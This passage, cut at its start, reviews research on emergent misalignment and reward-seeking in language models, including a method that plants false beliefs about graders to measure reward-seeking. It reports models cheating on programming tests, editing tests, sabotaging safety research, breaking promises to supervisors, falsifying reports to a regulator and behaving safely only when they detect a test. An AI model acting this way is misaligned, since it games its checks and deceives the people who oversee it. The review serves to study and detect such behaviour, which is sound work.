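| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

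Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's habits harder to change, whatever behavior is rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they could have settled the question by running the same test on their ordinary baseline.

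### When bad conduct spreads

The damage in the left-hand column is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after finding that language models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice and deceived people.

Reward can have the same effect without anyone choosing harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues, also in 2025, gave a model documents about reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, taken from real production training. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary, the model learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety research, although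 nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

Puri and Prakash found in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) that reward models can become misaligned too. They further trained two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as better. As a control, they used pairs of sound medical answers and labelled the more polite answer in each pair as better. The table shows the percentage of new pairs in which one of the models, built on Llama 3.1, then preferred the harmful answer.

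| Domain of the new pairs | Before | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Finance | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Law | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| All eight domains | 0 | 10 | 88 | 98 |

This matters for other models too, because developers download reward models to train them. A standard benchmark might not reveal the problem, since the altered models lost only about 5 points on it. The altered models did not always score harmful answers higher. On the open-ended questions used by Betley and colleagues, such as what the model would wish for, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 17 per cent of pairs after the medical training and 37 per cent after the financial training. It almost never did so when the question was about historical figures.

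Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying Llama language model on the same pairs. It came to assign a higher probability to the harmful answer about 70 per cent of the time, but none of the answers it wrote to the open-ended questions was misaligned. A network can evidently contain a preference that does not show in its behaviour.

### A character to play

One explanation for this spreading is that training selects a character. A language model learns to continue texts by all kinds of people, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this idea in 2026 as the persona selection model. On this view, a reward for one act favours any character likely to perform it.

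Suppose the model could play a careful assistant, who admits doubts about a citation 90 per cent of the time, or a careless one, who does so 30 per cent of the time. If training works like Bayesian inference about the character, each rewarded admission triples the odds that the model will play the careful assistant, and three admissions turn even odds into 27 to 1. A careful assistant is also less likely to cheat on a programming test, so cheating falls even though nobody rewarded honest programming.

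The same reasoning explains a 2025 finding by Wichers and colleagues. If prompts ask a model to misbehave during training, it misbehaves less afterwards without such prompts. Good and bad characters might both follow such a request, so following it is weak evidence of which one the model is playing.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also review evidence from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns made a model misbehave across many tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses features linked to explaining and advising, and that switching those features back on could repair the model. In both studies, changing the activity changed the behaviour, which is better evidence than a correlation.

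Still, a character may not be necessary. A reward model only scores responses and takes no part in the conversation, yet harmful preferences spread through it too. Puri and Prakash cite work by Soligo and colleagues that suggests a simpler explanation. A network can learn to misbehave in only one domain, but learning to misbehave in general fits the training data better for the same amount of change to its weights. This resembles the bias toward simplicity that Ngo expects to turn narrow values into broad ones.

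The persona account also leaves open which character a reward selects, because a student who always writes what the examiner wants to read would have given the same answer about the turmeric trial.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker behaves well wherever the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes it hard to detect. Reading the model's written reasoning only sometimes reveals it. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one.

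Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who report that finding in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took another approach. They changed what a model believed its grader wanted, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match. To change the belief, they trained the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that treated a false claim as true, such as that OpenAI's graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) to ordinary loops. The documents described what graders reward but never showed a model responding to it, so there was no behaviour to copy. The researchers avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a model may take such a statement for a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester hopes to see.

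Even if the model then writes comprehensions, it may not be reward-seeking. It could have inferred that users like them too, and Højmark and colleagues saw models make this kind of inference in early tests. They therefore wrote documents in which two authorities disagree. One copy of the model learns that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions at a rate of R₁ and the second at a rate of R₂, the measure of reward-seeking is

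log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive number means that the grader's preference has more influence than the users'. The measure uses the logarithms of the odds because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further.

To validate the method, the experimenters trained three models, each to please a different known authority (graders, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method nearly always identified the right one. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured graders. They may be right, but the method could also overstate the grader's influence. Comparisons between stages of one training run are safer, because every stage gets the same documents.

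### Promises at two stages of training

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that taught OpenAI's o3 model to solve problems and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four authorities (the fourth was fictional EU law) and two directions of disagreement. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

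On average, the grader's influence grew over the run relative to each of the other three authorities: users, leadership and EU law. The balance among those three changed much less, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or had more time to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks and weak or mixed in others.

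Another version of the experiment tested honesty, because whether a model uses loops hardly matters. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its work without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reward finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
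| Graders reward honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high with the first set of documents as with the second. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. The pattern was similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

In the bottom row, where both checkpoints believed that graders reward honesty, the late one kept its promises more often. An experimenter who ran only this ordinary test would have wrongly concluded that the training had made the model more honest.

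The result comes from one training run and fairly short tasks. Both sets of documents also unintentionally made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. But the method gave sensible results on two models that Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded these models for passing programming tests, and they had learned to edit the tests. The grader's average influence on the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that.

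vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on how a developer trains a model. But Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to write documents that worked reliably, and they warned that a negative result on a new model could mean only that its documents had failed.

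### Why varied training might favour the grader

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, offers a toy model of how reward-seeking could spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, x is their average reward and y is the average reward of the rest, the expected reward is

px + (1 − p)y

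Reward-seeking spreads while x is larger than y. The model also learns local skills, which are habits that earn reward in one environment without the model thinking about a grader. These skills raise y and can close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

Training in many environments can favour reward-seeking, because the habit of asking what the grader wants may carry over to every environment, while local skills may not. When reward-seeking is rare, the toy model implies that 1/p, where p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, falls by roughly x − y for each unit of training. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that one attempt in 100 is reward-seeking at first, so 1/p is 100, and that x − y in one environment starts at 0.4 and shrinks steadily to zero over 10 units of training. Training in that environment alone lowers 1/p by 2, so reward-seeking stays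 at about 1 per cent. With 45 environments and perfect carry-over between them, 1/p falls by 90, to 10, and reward-seeking rises to about 10 per cent. At around 50 environments, reward-seeking takes over. If only one attempt in 1,000 had been reward-seeking at first, this would have taken about 500 environments.

The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of relationship. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. Variety could favour reward-seeking even without more training, because spreading the same amount of training across more environments leaves less practice for each local skill, while the model can practise a general strategy in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a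 trait more or less common during training. Its measurements are meant to help researchers test arguments like this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

The toy model rests on strong assumptions, as its author says, including that local skills are of no use to a reward-seeker. One reader objected that learning a skill takes resources, so if reward-seeking works only with the help of local skills, the trained model might do better to improve those skills without considering the grader. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic works in many environments too, but isn't reward-seeking.

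The same equations predict that honesty will also spread as a general strategy if graders reward it everywhere. Whether training favours honesty or reward-seeking then depends on the difference in reward between them, which depends on the graders' mistakes. In Christiano's example, where a grader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good work, a reward-seeker that can foresee those mistakes gains up to 0.05 per task. If the graders made no mistakes, the two strategies would earn the same reward. For such cases, *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests that training can amplify whichever behaviour the model started with. Teaching a model to be honest before its main reinforcement learning begins might therefore matter a great deal.

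Training on varied tasks is also the usual fix for goal misgeneralisation, as it was in CoinRun. But it won't expose a model that seeks reward and can always tell what the grader wants, because that model will earn a high reward on every task, however varied the tasks are.

### Could the first study have found a reward-seeker?

The experiments mostly don't show whether the model came to value good conduct or only learned that graders reward it. The evaluations gave high scores for good conduct, so a model that had only learned that graders like honesty would have improved on them too. The control with helpfulness rewards shows that the content of the reward matters, but both explanations predict that. The prompts for bad medical advice don't separate them either, because a reward-seeking model that expected graders to favor sound advice would also have resisted. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked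 that another model could still catch misconduct by reading the trait-trained model's reasoning, but they didn't use that reasoning to find out why the model behaved well.

Their best evidence for a learned trait is that the model trained on health conversations cheated less at programming. Graders usually check whether code passes certain tests, so a reward-seeking model should have kept cheating. But the model may have identified an impossible task as a test of its honesty. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models can learn to appear safe only in situations that look like tests, sometimes with no loss of normal performance. The evidence on programming is also mixed. By another measure, the model trained on all the domains misbehaved on impossible tasks about as often as the baseline, in just under half of cases.

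An experimenter could separate the two lessons by training Jagadeesh and colleagues' models on Højmark and colleagues' documents. The best candidate is the model trained only on health, because nobody directly rewarded it for keeping promises while programming. One copy would learn that graders reward finishing the task and developers want honesty, and another would learn that graders reward honesty and developers want the task finished. Both would then be given the task with the forbidden tool, and the pattern of broken promises would depend on which lesson the model had originally learned.

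| What the training taught the model | Graders reward finishing, developers want honesty | Graders reward honesty, developers want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest | Few | Few |
| To satisfy the grader | Many | Few |
| To obey its developers | Few | Many |

The ordinary baseline should go through the same procedure. If neither model responded to the documents, the documents might have failed to change the models' beliefs, so the experimenter would also have to ask both models what graders want. A third copy should be given documents that mention honesty just as often but attribute no preference to anyone, since mentioning honesty seems to reduce lying by itself. To measure how strongly the model favors honesty, the experimenter could make the consequences of leaving the task unfinished steadily worse and see when the model lies.

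Researchers could run this test without access to OpenAI's models. Samyani and Jozdien have published their trait-trained models, and vigji has published documents that they could adapt. If a trait-trained model broke few promises in both conditions and the baseline did not, that would be good evidence that rewarding good conduct can teach honesty itself. If the trait-trained model broke many promises whenever it believed graders wanted the task finished, its high scores elsewhere would mostly reflect a good understanding of graders.
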